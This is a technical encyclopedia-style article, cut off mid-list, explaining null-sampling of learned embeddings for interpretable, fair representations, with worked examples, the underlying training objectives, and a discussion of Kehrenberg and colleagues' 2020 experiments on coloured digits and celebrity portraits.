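# Null-sampling: inspecting what regions of a learned embedding encode

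## What null-sampling is

Null-sampling is a procedure for inspecting part of a neural network's internal representation of an input. An analyst sets that part to zero, uses a decoder to turn the edited representation back into an image, a text or a table row, and compares the result with the output from the full representation. The differences show what the zeroed part contributed. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) named the procedure in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, as part of work on fair image classifiers. They wanted to hide an attribute such as gender from a later classifier and let people see in a picture what the hiding had changed.

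### Encoding, decoding and zeroing

Researchers call the internal description an embedding. It is a list of numbers, written z, that a network called the encoder computes from an input x. The encoder may be a whole network built for the purpose, or the first several layers of a network that does something else, such as classify. A decoder is a function that maps an embedding to something in the format of the input. A region is any part of an embedding that an analyst edits as a unit. It is often a set of coordinates, such as the last ten numbers in the list. It can also be a set of directions (a subspace), since a property such as colour may be encoded across many coordinates in fixed proportions, with no single coordinate reserved for it.

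Kehrenberg and colleagues divide the embedding into two regions and write z = [z_u, z_b]. Their training pushes information about one attribute, s, into the reserved region z_b and out of the kept region z_u. With f for the encoder and g for the decoder, null-sampling then takes four steps:

1. Encode the input: f(x) = [z_u, z_b].
2. Decode the embedding as it stands, which gives the ordinary reconstruction, g([z_u, z_b]).
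3. Write zeros over z_b and decode again, which gives the null-sample x_u = g([z_u, 0]).
4. Compare x_u with the ordinary reconstruction.

An analyst can also zero the kept region instead, which gives x_b = g([0, z_b]) and shows what the reserved region contributes by itself. The same steps apply to any embedding that has a decoder, but without the special training, someone first has to find the region.

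The simplest way to get a decoder is to train it together with an encoder, as an autoencoder. The encoder turns x into z, the decoder rebuilds x from z, and training reduces the error between the original and the rebuilt version. When z is shorter than x, some information is usually lost, and the networks tend to keep whatever lowers the error most. This training doesn't give zero any particular meaning. If a coordinate of z is between 40 and 60 for every training image, the decoder has never been trained on a 0 there, so its output for one is unpredictable.

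A variational autoencoder (VAE) goes some way towards fixing that. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, present it as a method for learning a generative model and its encoder jointly. For each input the encoder produces a mean and a spread rather than a single point, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

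The expectation measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input. The KL divergence penalises the encoder's distribution q(z|x) for differing from a fixed prior p(z), which is typically a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. Zero is therefore in the middle of the values that the decoder receives. One of the two models in the 2020 work was a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives z_u and a code for the label of s. This code serves as the reserved region, and null-sampling replaces it with zeros.

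An invertible network needs no separate decoder, because it has an exact inverse and g is simply f⁻¹. The building block in *NICE* (2014) is the coupling layer. Split the input into two parts, pass x_1 through unchanged, and shift x_2 by some function m of x_1:

y_1 = x_1, y_2 = x_2 + m(x_1).

Subtraction undoes the layer: x_2 = y_2 − m(y_1). The function m can be any neural network, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting m. For example, if m squares its input, it loses the sign, but the layer still maps (−2, 5) to (−2, 9) and subtraction recovers (−2, 5). Alternate layers swap the roles of the two parts, and every coordinate can influence every other only after at least three layers. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives a version that rescales one part as well as shifting it, and its inner networks can also be any neural networks.

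The embedding therefore has as many numbers as the input (12,288 for a colour image 64 pixels on a side), and no information is lost until the analyst sets entries to zero. Kehrenberg and colleagues preferred this design for that reason. They also trained the network to give its embeddings a standard normal distribution, so that zero is again the mean.

### A case worked by hand

Take an "image" that consists of three readings from 0 to 10: the brightness of an upper pixel, the brightness of a lower pixel, and the redness of the whole. The encoder keeps two numbers:

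z_1 = (upper − lower) / 4, z_2 = (redness − 5) / 3.

So z_1 holds shape (whether the bright spot is up or down) and z_2 holds colour. The decoder is linear apart from a constant:

g(z) = (5, 5, 5) + z_1 · (2, −2, 0) + z_2 · (0, 0, 3).

The image (9, 1, 8), a red spot at the top, encodes to (2, 1). Decoding (2, 1) unchanged, and then with each number set to zero in turn, gives the following.

| Embedding | Decoded output | What it looks like |
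|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), nothing zeroed | (9, 1, 8) | red spot at the top |
| (2, 0), colour zeroed | (9, 1, 5) | spot at the top, middling tint |
| (0, 1), shape zeroed | (5, 5, 8) | even red patch, no spot |
| (0, 0), both zeroed | (5, 5, 5) | the decoder's constant |

Subtracting the colour null-sample from the reconstruction leaves (0, 0, 3), which is everything the colour number contributed. For shape, the difference is (4, −4, 0). The two differences add up to the gap between the reconstruction and (5, 5, 5), but only because the decoder is linear. In a deep decoder, the effect of zeroing colour can depend on the shape, so the differences need not add up, and one input's null-sample may be a poor guide to another's.

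Zero produces a medium tint here because the encoder first subtracts 5 from the redness. If the encoder had stored redness divided by 3, with a matching decoder, zero would have meant no red. For this reason, some researchers use a mean, a random draw or another input's values instead of zero.

The null-sampled output has to be compared with the reconstruction, not with the input. The encoder records the difference between the two pixels but drops their sum, so the image (9, 3, 8) encodes to (1.5, 1) and is reconstructed as (8, 2, 8). Zeroing colour in the embedding changes the output to (8, 2, 5). Both pixels are one lower than in the input, but they are also one lower in the reconstruction, so zeroing colour did not dim them.

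### Holding, drawing and using

The toy case is easy to interpret because its builder knows what each number means, but nobody knows this for a trained network. A null-sample directly shows only what information this decoder draws from a region. It does not directly show what information the region holds or whether the model uses that information for its task.

Suppose the decoder above multiplied z_2 by (0, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 3). Every output image would have a redness of 5, and zeroing z_2 would change nothing. An analyst who judged the embedding by the null-sample would conclude that z_2 was empty, even though the embedding still recorded colour exactly. A null-sample can also make z_2 seem to encode more than it does. If red images in the training data were usually bright, the decoder might learn (1, 1, 3). Zeroing z_2 would then dim both pixels, although the encoder computes z_2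 from redness alone.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the general form of the gap between holding and drawing. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure the messages carry a great deal of information about the sender's plans, since somebody with unlimited computation could decipher them. To anyone else they are close to useless. The proposal is to define information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer can actually run:

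I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log-loss that any predictor in V achieves on Y with access to X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible predictor, their difference equals Shannon's mutual information. With a realistic V, the difference can be near zero for the enciphered text and large for the deciphered text, even though deciphering adds no Shannon information. A decoder is more limited than any such family because it is a single fixed function, trained to rebuild inputs.

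To find out what a region of a learned embedding encodes, analysts usually train a probe afterwards, which is a classifier that predicts an attribute from that region. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the attribute, and a sufficiently flexible one can score well by exploiting noise.

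An embedding can encode information that a model does not use. Suppose a classifier attached to the toy embedding outputs "up" whenever z_1 is positive. It ignores z_2, so zeroing the colour changes the decoded picture but none of the classifications. Trained models can behave like this. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another encode linguistic properties the task does not need. In synthetic tasks, probes recovered such properties well above chance even when the researchers had distributed them through the data as random noise.

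The mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses runs in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid. The model keeps a vector for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector from which it makes its prediction. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy, yet overwriting that vector with the one from an image with a different count changed the prediction only in the final layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered little of the count from the vectors for patches that contained shapes, but replacing them with vectors from another image still flipped the answer. This is a single model on synthetic images, and Huang and Chang call their explanation preliminary, but the result is enough to refute any rule that readable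 information is information in use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Deleting features that a probe and the model both relied on flipped the model's output substantially more than deleting equally many features that mattered only to the probe.

Testing whether a model uses the encoded information requires feeding the edited embedding back into the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this with language models, removing a property from the representation and measuring the effect on the main task. In the notation above, if h is the rest of the model, the test compares h([z_u, z_b]) with h([z_u, 0]). The edit can be the same one that produces a null-sample, but the test doesn't use a decoder or require anyone to inspect an image.

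### Where the procedure came from

Zeroing activations and projecting what remains back to pixels predates the term "null-sampling". In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) investigated what a single activation in an image classifier responds to. They set every other activation in its layer to zero and ran the layer backwards through a "deconvnet", which reverses the classifier's operations one layer at a time. One of those operations, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and discards its location, so they recorded the locations during the forward pass and reused them in the deconvnet.

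In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much that shortcut mattered by holding the recorded information fixed and replacing the chosen activation with a random one, or with a random mixture of all of them. The pictures from the deeper layers barely changed, so most of what they showed had come from the input image through the shortcut. A null-sample can have the same problem whenever its decoder receives anything besides the embedding.

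*GeneGAN* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) later used zeros to train a face-editing model. It encodes a face as a background part A and an object part u, where the object might be a smile or a pair of glasses. Decoding (A, 0) gives the same face without the object. A penalty called the nulling loss pushes u towards zero for faces that lack the object, so zero represents its absence. In the 2020 embeddings, zero represents the average, and a null-sample should come out gender-neutral.

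*DNA-GAN* (Xiao, Hong and Ma, 2017) extended the scheme to several attributes at once. As Xiao and colleagues note with their code, they replaced the nulling loss with an "annihilating operation" that overwrites the relevant piece with zeros. Without this operation, the encoder could put the entire face into the piece meant for glasses. Swapping that piece between two people would then swap their whole faces, and the results would still look realistic, so the network that checks for realism would not penalize them. With the operation, a face encoded this way would have to be rebuilt from zeros alone, so training pushes everything except the glasses into the rest of the code.

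The fairness literature supplied the other ingredients. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, translated each input x into a fair version x̃ that a person could look at, on the assumption that features add up:

φ(x) = φ(x̃) + φ(x̂),

where φ is a fixed feature map. Among examples with the favourable label, training makes φ(x̃) as independent of the protected attribute as it can and makes the residual φ(x̂) depend on it. On celebrity portraits with gender as the attribute, the translation altered mainly the eyes and lips. Kehrenberg and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, came to think a linear split too crude for the way that sensitive and other attributes relate.

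Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, split the embedding itself, giving each sensitive attribute its own coordinate b_i. A user who needs fairness with respect to one or more attributes deletes their coordinates or replaces them with noise. The model has a decoder, but they evaluated the edited embeddings by the accuracy and fairness of classifiers trained on them.

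Null-sampling combines that removable region with the earlier aim of producing a result people can look at. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish it from annihilation, which is meant to keep training from going wrong. Null-sampling instead produces its output from a network that has finished training. On a table of census records, however, they got better results by also feeding null-samples to the adversary during training. The adversary is the classifier that tries to predict s from what the encoder has kept.

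## Training an embedding with a region reserved for one attribute

Kehrenberg and colleagues' training method puts the information about the attribute s into z_b, so an analyst knows in advance to set z_b to zero. They designed the method for cases where the labelled data do not distinguish s from the target.

### Why the labelled data are not enough

The simplest example is a set of coloured handwritten digits. In the labelled training set, each digit has its own colour (zeros are cyan, ones blue, eights red). The target y is the digit and the attribute s is the colour. A classifier can get every training image right from colour alone, and it tends to do so because colour is easier to learn than shape. It then fails on test images, where the colours are random. A mortgage lender may have a similar problem, because it observes repayment only for people who received a loan, and they may differ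 demographically from the people who apply.

Removing colour from the embedding doesn't help if these are the only data. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved a limit on what any removal method can achieve:

I(z_u; y) ≤ I(z_u; s) + H(y|s).

Here I is mutual information, which is zero for independent variables, and H(y|s) is the uncertainty about y that remains once s is known. The inequality holds because an embedding cannot contain more information about y than about y and s together. That joint information equals I(z_u; s) + I(z_u; y|s), and the last term cannot exceed H(y|s). If each digit has exactly one colour, H(y|s) is zero, so an embedding with no information about colour has none about the digit either. The loss is only partial when s predicts y imperfectly. For example, if s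 predicts a balanced yes-or-no target correctly nine times out of ten in both groups, H(y|s) is 0.47 bits, so an embedding with no information about s can contain at most 0.47 of the one bit in y.

Removal methods trained on such data tend to leave s in the features. Li and colleagues deleted every blond man and every woman without blond hair from a set of celebrity portraits, then trained six published methods to predict blond hair without relying on sex. On a balanced test set, the methods scored between 63% and 67%, compared with 66% for an ordinary classifier. The estimated information about sex in their features was 0.55 to 0.57, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary classifier.

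Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore add a second data set, the representative set, which has labels for s but not for y. It comes from the population on which the classifier will be used. In that population s and y should be nearly independent, so H(y|s) is large and the limit no longer matters. They argue that such data are realistic to obtain, because demographic information is often available from a census or electoral roll while target labels are scarce. The encoder first trains on the representative set alone. It then encodes the labelled training set, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict y from the kept region z_u, which should no longer contain the shortcut.

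The assumption of near-independence can fail. Kehrenberg's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Learning with biased data*, describes the second set as free of bias, but real populations also contain correlations. Wearing lipstick is correlated with gender in almost any collection of portraits, so an encoder that removes information about gender will also remove much of the information about lipstick. For this reason, the 2020 experiments did not use "wearing lipstick" as a target.

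The s labels are not always needed. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) uses a second set with no labels. Suppose the labelled set contains green twos, purple twos and green fours, while the unlabelled set also contains purple fours. A second network receives the embeddings of a whole group of images and predicts which set the group came from. It can do this by detecting purple fours if the embeddings still encode colour, so training the encoder to make the prediction fail pushes colour out of the embeddings. The groups have to contain every combination in roughly equal numbers, or the encoder may learn to remove the wrong information. The method therefore first clusters the unlabelled images and samples evenly from the clusters.

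### The objective

The encoder should keep as much of the input as it can while z_u remains independent of s. As a single quantity to minimise over the encoder's parameters θ, this is

E[−log p_θ(x)] + λ I(z_u; s).

The first term is low when the model assigns high probability to the data. The second term is a penalty weighted by λ. Neither term uses the target y, so the representative set does not need to include it.

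Nobody can compute the mutual information directly for a deep network, but a classifier can estimate it. By definition,

I(z_u; s) = H(s) − H(s|z_u).

Let g_φ be a classifier with parameters φ that takes z_u and outputs a probability for each value of s, and let L_c be its average cross-entropy on the true labels. L_c is never below H(s|z_u), and it reaches that value only if the classifier outputs the true probabilities. The penalty therefore equals the maximum over φ of H(s) − L_c. Training cannot change H(s), which depends only on the data, so it drops out and leaves

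min over θ, max over φ: E[−log p_θ(x)] − λ L_c(g_φ(z_u), s).

Training adjusts the classifier g, which is the adversary, to lower L_c, and adjusts the encoder to raise it. Kehrenberg and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign in front of log p_θ(x), which, taken literally, would train the encoder to make the data as improbable as possible. The minus sign above follows from the penalty form and agrees with their description of training as maximising log p(x).

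In a set with equal numbers of men and women, H(s) is 0.69 nats (natural-log units), which is also the loss of an adversary that assigns each gender a probability of 0.5. If the adversary reaches a loss of 0.50, z_u still contains at least 0.19 nats of information about gender. It may contain more, because a better classifier might reach a lower loss. Attributes do sometimes remain detectable after this kind of training.

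One training step on the representative set goes as follows:

1. Encode a batch of inputs and compute −log p_θ(x), or a substitute for it.
2. Pass z_u to the adversary through a gradient reversal layer, and compute L_c from the s labels.
3. Run backpropagation once on the sum of the two losses, and update both networks.

The gradient reversal layer copies its input in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. The adversary comes after this layer, so it receives the ordinary gradient and learns to lower L_c, while the encoder comes before the layer and receives the reversed gradient. In the commands that Kehrenberg and colleagues published with their code, the adversary's loss has a weight of 0.01 and the likelihood has a weight of 1.

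### The conditional autoencoder

In the simpler of their two models, the conditional VAE, the code for s that the decoder receives is a one-hot vector. It has one entry for each possible value, with a 1 for the actual value and 0 elsewhere. Encoder and decoder maximise

E[log p(x|z_u, s) − log g(s|z_u)] − β KL(q(z_u|x) ‖ p(z_u)).

The middle term is the adversary's loss. The other terms form the usual objective for this kind of model, with a weight β on the divergence from the normal prior, and are used in place of log p(x). Because the decoder receives s as an input, the encoder can leave s out of z_u without making the reconstruction worse.

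The one-hot code makes null-sampling possible here. If a single number represented gender, with 0 for women and 1 for men, setting it to zero would turn every face into a woman's. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the two codes, (0, 0) stands for neither. However, the decoder never receives (0, 0) in training, so its output for that code may not be meaningful.

For images, both halves of the model use gated convolutions, with four levels for the digits and five for the portraits. Training lasts 50 epochs with β = 0.01 for digits, and 100 epochs with β = 1 for portraits. The main text gives the embedding's size as 256 numbers, but the appendix gives 8 × 8 feature maps with 3 channels for digits (192 numbers) and 16 for portraits (1,024 numbers).

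Kehrenberg and colleagues expected this design to cause problems because the label is coarse. Men's and women's faces differ in many graded ways, and one bit cannot specify them. The decoder has to get the remaining detail from z_u, so the reconstruction term pushes gender-related detail into z_u while the adversary's loss pushes it out. The same conflict arises in the coloured digits when the colours vary around their means. The label gives only the mean, so the encoder has to supply the actual shade, which reveals the label. In principle, the encoder could avoid the conflict by recording only the deviation from the mean, which carries no information about s. But nothing leads the network to that solution, and it becomes harder to find as the colours begin to overlap.

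Some later models also reserve part of the embedding for one attribute. *FairDRL-ST* (2025), which predicts mobility, splits the embedding into a sensitive part and a non-sensitive part, but its decoder rebuilds the input from the non-sensitive part and the true value of s. Zeroing the sensitive part would therefore not change the decoder's output, and an analyst could null only the label s.

The alternative is to let the encoder compute the reserved region, which can then hold more than a label. The 2022 method does this with an autoencoder whose decoder takes both regions as input. The same group's 2020 method uses an invertible network.

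### The invertible network

The network consists mostly of coupling layers that rescale as well as shift:

y_1 = x_1, y_2 = a(x_1) · x_2 + m(x_1),

where a and m are neural networks and the product is taken number by number. The inverse is x_2 = (y_2 − m(y_1)) / a(y_1), which requires that a is never zero.

Because the mapping is invertible, the likelihood term has an exact value. Write h_0 = x for the input, h_i for the output of layer i, and z for the last output. The change-of-variables formula gives

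log p(x) = log p(z) + Σ_i log |det(∂h_i / ∂h_{i−1})|,

where p(z) is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate, independently. The determinant measures how much a layer stretches or shrinks volume. In one dimension, if z = (x − 50) / 10, then log p(x) = log p(z) − log 10. Without this correction the network could get a high score by shrinking every image towards zero, where the normal density is greatest. For a coupling layer the determinant is cheap to compute: it is the product of the scales a(x_1), since x_1 passes through unchanged.

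The likelihood term also brings each coordinate's mean over the representative set toward zero. How close the mean gets depends on how well the trained network fits the normal distribution.

For images, the layers follow the design of Glow, an earlier invertible image model. Between coupling layers, invertible 1 × 1 convolutions mix the channels, and reshaping steps reduce width and height while adding channels. The networks inside each coupling layer have three convolutional layers with 512 filters each. The last convolutional layer starts with all weights at zero, so the coupling layer initially copies its input.

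Scales can cause numerical trouble, since a value of a near zero makes the inverse explode. Kehrenberg and colleagues found that training became much more stable when they computed the scale as

a = σ(f(x_1)) + 0.5,

where f is the inner network's raw output and σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1. The scale then stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and it equals 1 when f is zero, as it is at the start. One layer can at most halve a number or enlarge it by half, and its inverse can at most double one.

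The released commands also prepare the images by reducing each colour channel from 256 levels to 32 and adding random noise. Adding noise is a standard precaution when fitting continuous densities, because a network could otherwise raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating density on the few values that occur.

Tables are harder because most columns in the census data set are categories or yes-or-no entries. Kehrenberg and colleagues first trained an ordinary autoencoder on the table and gave its embeddings to the invertible network. Decoding a null-sample then requires running the invertible network backwards and passing the result through the autoencoder's decoder. The combination is no longer lossless because the autoencoder discards some information before the invertible network receives it.

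### What invertibility guarantees

Invertibility guarantees that z_u and z_b together determine the network's input exactly, so together they contain everything in it that bears on y, but it does not determine which region holds what. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that z_u must contain the information about y as long as z_b does not, but nothing in the objective enforces that condition. Suppose one coordinate of z_u encodes smiling and one coordinate of z_b encodes an irrelevant detail of the background. Swapping them leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the normal distribution is the same for every coordinate, and the adversary can predict gender no better than before. The two networks therefore do equally well on the objective, although a classifier trained on z_u can detect smiles only before the swap.

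Even the conditional statement isn't strictly true. Let y be +1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, let s be +1 for men and −1 for women, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. Consider an encoder with

z_u = y · s, z_b = s.

The mapping is invertible because y = z_u · z_b. The kept region, z_u, is independent of s, so the adversary can predict s no better than chance. Neither z_u nor the reserved region, z_b, contains information about y on its own. For example, z_u is +1 for both smiling men and unsmiling women. In a labelled training set where y always equals s, z_u would be +1 for every example.

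The 2022 experiments suggest that a trained network can learn such an awkward code, though it is unlikely to do so when a simpler one is available. In one setting, the labelled set had no purple digits. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an encoder could then group green twos with purple fours and green fours with purple twos, and that only neural networks' tendency towards simpler solutions prevents this. Across 30 runs the median result was good, but several runs failed badly, and their reconstructions suggested that the encoder had learned the mixed grouping. That setting has no s labels on the second set, so it gives the encoder less guidance than the 2020 method does.

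A more direct way to keep y out of the reserved region is to train an adversary on that region as well. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) divides an encoder's output into a target part and a residual part, and gives each predictor an adversary that reads the other part. An adversary that predicts y from the residual part penalises any target information there. This requires y labels, which the representative set by definition lacks.

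### How large to make the reserved region

In the 2020 method, only the size of z_b limits how much information about the target it can hold. Kehrenberg and colleagues tested six sizes of z_b on the portraits, whose embeddings have 12,288 numbers. The gap is the absolute difference between the rates of positive predictions for men and women, so zero is ideal.

| Numbers in z_b | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Share of the embedding |
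|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.0082% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.0245% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.0410% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.0820% |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.2442% |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.4070% |

With one or three reserved numbers, the method did no better than a classifier trained on the unmodified images, which had an accuracy of 0.61 and a gap of 0.63 with the most strongly biased labels. The network probably could not learn to compress all the scattered signs of gender into so few coordinates, and left the rest in z_u. Capacity in the strict sense can't be the reason, since a single real number can record a binary label.

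Reserving 50 numbers instead of 10 lowered accuracy by 16 points, although 50 is less than half a percent of the embedding. Evidently z_b had absorbed information about the target. The gap between groups also widened, probably because a classifier with less information about the target relies more on whatever traces of gender remain in z_u.

Sizes of 5 and 10 give the same result, so the authors conclude that the method is not overly sensitive to the size of the reserved region. But the useful range in this table lies somewhere between 4 and 29, out of more than twelve thousand possible sizes, and someone with a new data set would not know which to try. The released commands reserve a fraction of 0.001 for portraits and 0.002 for digits, or about 12 and 6 numbers.

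A user also could not find the right size by repeating the experiment. The accuracies above come from a test set with y labels in which s and y are not associated, and the method is meant for people who have no such labels for tuning. Tuning for accuracy on the biased labels they do have would favour leaving s in place, so they have to choose the size using s alone.

The appendix's rule for choosing the size of z_b is wrong as written. It recommends training a classifier to predict s from z_b on held-out representative data. If accuracy is above chance, z_b should grow; if it is at chance, z_b is either the right size or too large. But z_b is supposed to contain s, so following the rule would mean enlarging z_b even when the split had succeeded. The reasoning works for z_u, which suggests a slip in the subscript. If a classifier can predict s from z_u, z_b may be too small to absorb s and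 should grow. If it cannot, z_b may be larger than necessary, and one can shrink it until s becomes predictable from z_u, then go back one step.

The more recent *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) learns the size of the reserved region during training. It puts a number from the embedding in the kept region if that number varies less among inputs with the same y than among inputs with the same s, and in the reserved region otherwise. On portraits, with attractiveness as the target and gender as the attribute, this put 178 of 512 numbers (35%) in the reserved region. This fraction differs from the 2020 ones partly because an invertible network has to store every detail of the image, while this embedding only has to support a classification. The method needs y labels during training, so it does not replace the 2020 procedure where those labels are missing or misleading.

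*FairSplit* also provides evidence that a reserved region is worth having. An ordinary classifier had a gap between men and women of 52.8 percentage points. Penalising dependence on gender across the whole embedding, with no reserved region, reduced the gap to 26.6 points. Adding the learned split reduced it to 22.2, and pushing gender into the reserved region reduced it to 18.3. All three variants had similar average precision, between 80.1 and 80.7, compared with 84.5 for the ordinary classifier. Probes could still recover gender from the reserved region, which is the condition for enlarging that region under the 2020 rule.

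### Keeping the adversary effective

In adversarial training, whatever size is chosen, the encoder can defeat the current adversary without removing any information. Suppose the adversary predicts "male" whenever the seventh number in z_u is positive. If the encoder flips the sign of that number, the adversary's predictions become worse than chance, but gender is as easy to read from z_u as before. The adversary then adapts, the encoder flips the sign back, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this can happen however powerful the adversary is.

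They considered two remedies and found both incomplete. Training the adversary to convergence before every encoder step doesn't prevent the cycle. Training z_b to predict s avoids the cycle, but doesn't ensure that z_u is free of information about s. For example, faces contain many signs of gender, and z_b could predict gender perfectly from a few of them while the others remain in z_u. A perfect fit to the normal distribution would prevent this by making the two regions independent, but real networks don't fit perfectly.

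The final method uses several adversaries at once and restarts each with a fixed probability at the end of every epoch. An encoder that has adapted to one adversary is still trained against the others. With the settings for portraits, about three of the ten adversaries are restarted after each epoch.

| Invertible network | Coloured digits | Portraits | Census table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels × depth of each level | 3 × 16 | 3 × 32 | 1 × 1 |
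| Input to the adversary | z_u | z_u | null-samples |
| Number of adversaries | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of a restart per epoch | 0.2 | 0.33 | none given |
| Training epochs | 200 | 30 | none given |

The learning rate was 0.0003 for the encoder and adversaries, with batches of 128. Some settings differ in the released commands, which specify a depth of 24 and three adversaries for digits, and batch sizes of 256 for digits and 32 for portraits. Giving null-samples to the adversary, as in the census experiment, means running the network both forwards and backwards at every step. This took a lot of computation for the deep image networks, and it was also less stable in preliminary trials.

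Some methods use a statistical measure of dependence instead of an adversary. One such measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares the similarities between embeddings with the similarities between labels. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention these measures but decided against them because they could compare groups only in pairs. That objection no longer seems strong, since Shkabrii and colleagues used HSIC as their penalty with three racial groups and with four combinations of gender and age. However, a non-linear probe could still recover the attribute from their kept region.

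*Gradient Routing* (2024) reserves regions by controlling which parts of the network learn from which examples. An autoencoder trains on handwritten digits, and each image's label determines where its gradient can flow, so digits 0 to 4 update only the top half of the embedding and digits 5 to 9 only the bottom half. A separate decoder, trained to rebuild images from the bottom half alone, produces nearly constant output for digits 0 to 4. The method cleanly separates two kinds of images, but gender and smiling occur together in the same face, so routing whole images by label would not by itself separate those attributes.

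## Reading the decoded images: the 2020 experiments

Kehrenberg and colleagues tested the conditional autoencoder and the invertible network on coloured digits, celebrity portraits and census records. The digits are the easiest to judge because anyone can see whether a null-sample has lost its colour and kept its shape, as it should, since colour and shape are unrelated in the representative set by construction. The portraits take more interpretation because nobody knows exactly what a portrait without gender should look like.

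### Coloured digits

In the labelled training set, each digit has a mean colour, and each image's colour is drawn from a normal distribution around that mean. The spread, σ, ranges from 0 to 0.05 in steps of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is full brightness. In the representative and test sets, each image's colour comes from one of the ten distributions, chosen at random.

A larger σ is supposed to make the colours overlap and so weaken the shortcut from colour to digit. But if σ is a standard deviation, as Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it, the colours hardly ever overlap. The closest mean colours are half the scale apart, which is ten standard deviations even at σ = 0.05. The claimed effect would make sense if the σ values were variances, since a variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 0.22.

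The two main baselines were a plain convolutional network that received the unmodified images and Ln2L (*Learning Not to Learn*), a 2019 method by Kim and colleagues that penalises mutual information between a network's features and the unwanted attribute. Neither used the representative set, so some of the new models' advantage comes from having more data.

The null-samples from both new models had lost almost all their colour. The invertible network's accuracy stayed steady as σ rose, while the autoencoder's was slightly higher at low σ but then fell. Kehrenberg and colleagues had expected this weakness in a decoder that receives only a coarse label. Ln2L matched the plain network at σ = 0 and did worse at every other value of σ.

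The decoded images were most informative in a transfer test. Someone without a representative set from the right population might have to use a similar dataset instead, so Kehrenberg and colleagues trained both encoders on 24,000 coloured images of letters, Japanese characters and clothing, then applied them to the digits. Both models lost accuracy. The invertible network's null-samples kept nearly all of the shape but also some colour. The autoencoder's null-samples sometimes showed a different digit from the input.

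That difference explains the accuracy figures. The autoencoder's accuracy was about the same at every σ because the classifier was learning from images whose shapes no longer reliably matched their labels. The invertible network's accuracy rose with σ, as the leftover colour became a less useful shortcut. The accuracies alone could not have shown whether the problem was leftover colour or damaged shapes.

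The unfamiliar training images may not be the only reason that digits changed identity. The researchers also raised the weight on the KL divergence from 0.01 to 1 in this test to keep the autoencoder stable, and a heavier weight makes an autoencoder discard more detail.

### Two decoded images for each input

Kehrenberg and colleagues show each null-sample x_u beside x_b, the image decoded from the reserved region alone. For a red 8, x_u should be an 8 of no particular colour, and x_b should be reddish with no recognisable digit.

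In the captions to their portraits, Kehrenberg and colleagues correctly describe x_u as using only information unrelated to s. But they describe x_b as using only information related to "¬s" (everything other than s), which is backwards. They trained z_b to hold s, so x_b should show gender and as little else as possible.

For any property of the input, such as a smile, there are four possible outcomes:

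| Where the property is visible | Simplest reading |
|---|---|
| In x_u only | The decoder draws it from the kept region |
| In x_b only | The decoder draws it from the reserved region |
| In both | Both regions contribute, or the decoder adds it to every image |
| In neither | The decoder needs both regions together, or loses the property anyway |

Two more images help with the ambiguous cases. Decoding an all-zero embedding shows what the decoder adds by default. If that image has a smile, a smile in x_b may come from the decoder rather than from z_b. The ordinary reconstruction shows what the decoder loses even when it receives the full embedding.

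An invertible network reconstructs its input exactly, so the original image can serve as the reconstruction. The autoencoder loses detail, but the 2020 figure of its portraits shows only the originals, x_u, and x_b. Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute the blur in these images to the model's conflicting objectives, but without the ordinary reconstructions, a reader can't tell how much of the blur the autoencoder would produce even with the code for gender intact. Their 2022 follow-up adds the reconstruction as a separate column.

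The autoencoder's x_b also contains very little, because its reserved region is only the label. With z_u at zero, the decoder receives the same input for every man and produces the same image. In the invertible network, z_b contains several numbers, so x_b can differ between men. The 2022 work usefully checks whether x_b varies with the target. The x_b images should all be smiling or all unsmiling, whatever the expressions in the originals.

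### Accuracy and fairness on portraits

CelebA is a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as gender, age group and smiling. Kehrenberg and colleagues cropped the images to 64 × 64 pixels and chose gender as s. They used smiling and high cheekbones as targets, both of which are harder to learn than gender.

To create the bias, they set aside a random part of the data and divided it in two. One half-set, D_eq, contains the faces for which s and y have the same sign, and the other, D_opp, contains the rest. A mixing factor η controls the combination:

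- for η ≤ ½, all of D_eq and a fraction 2η of D_opp;
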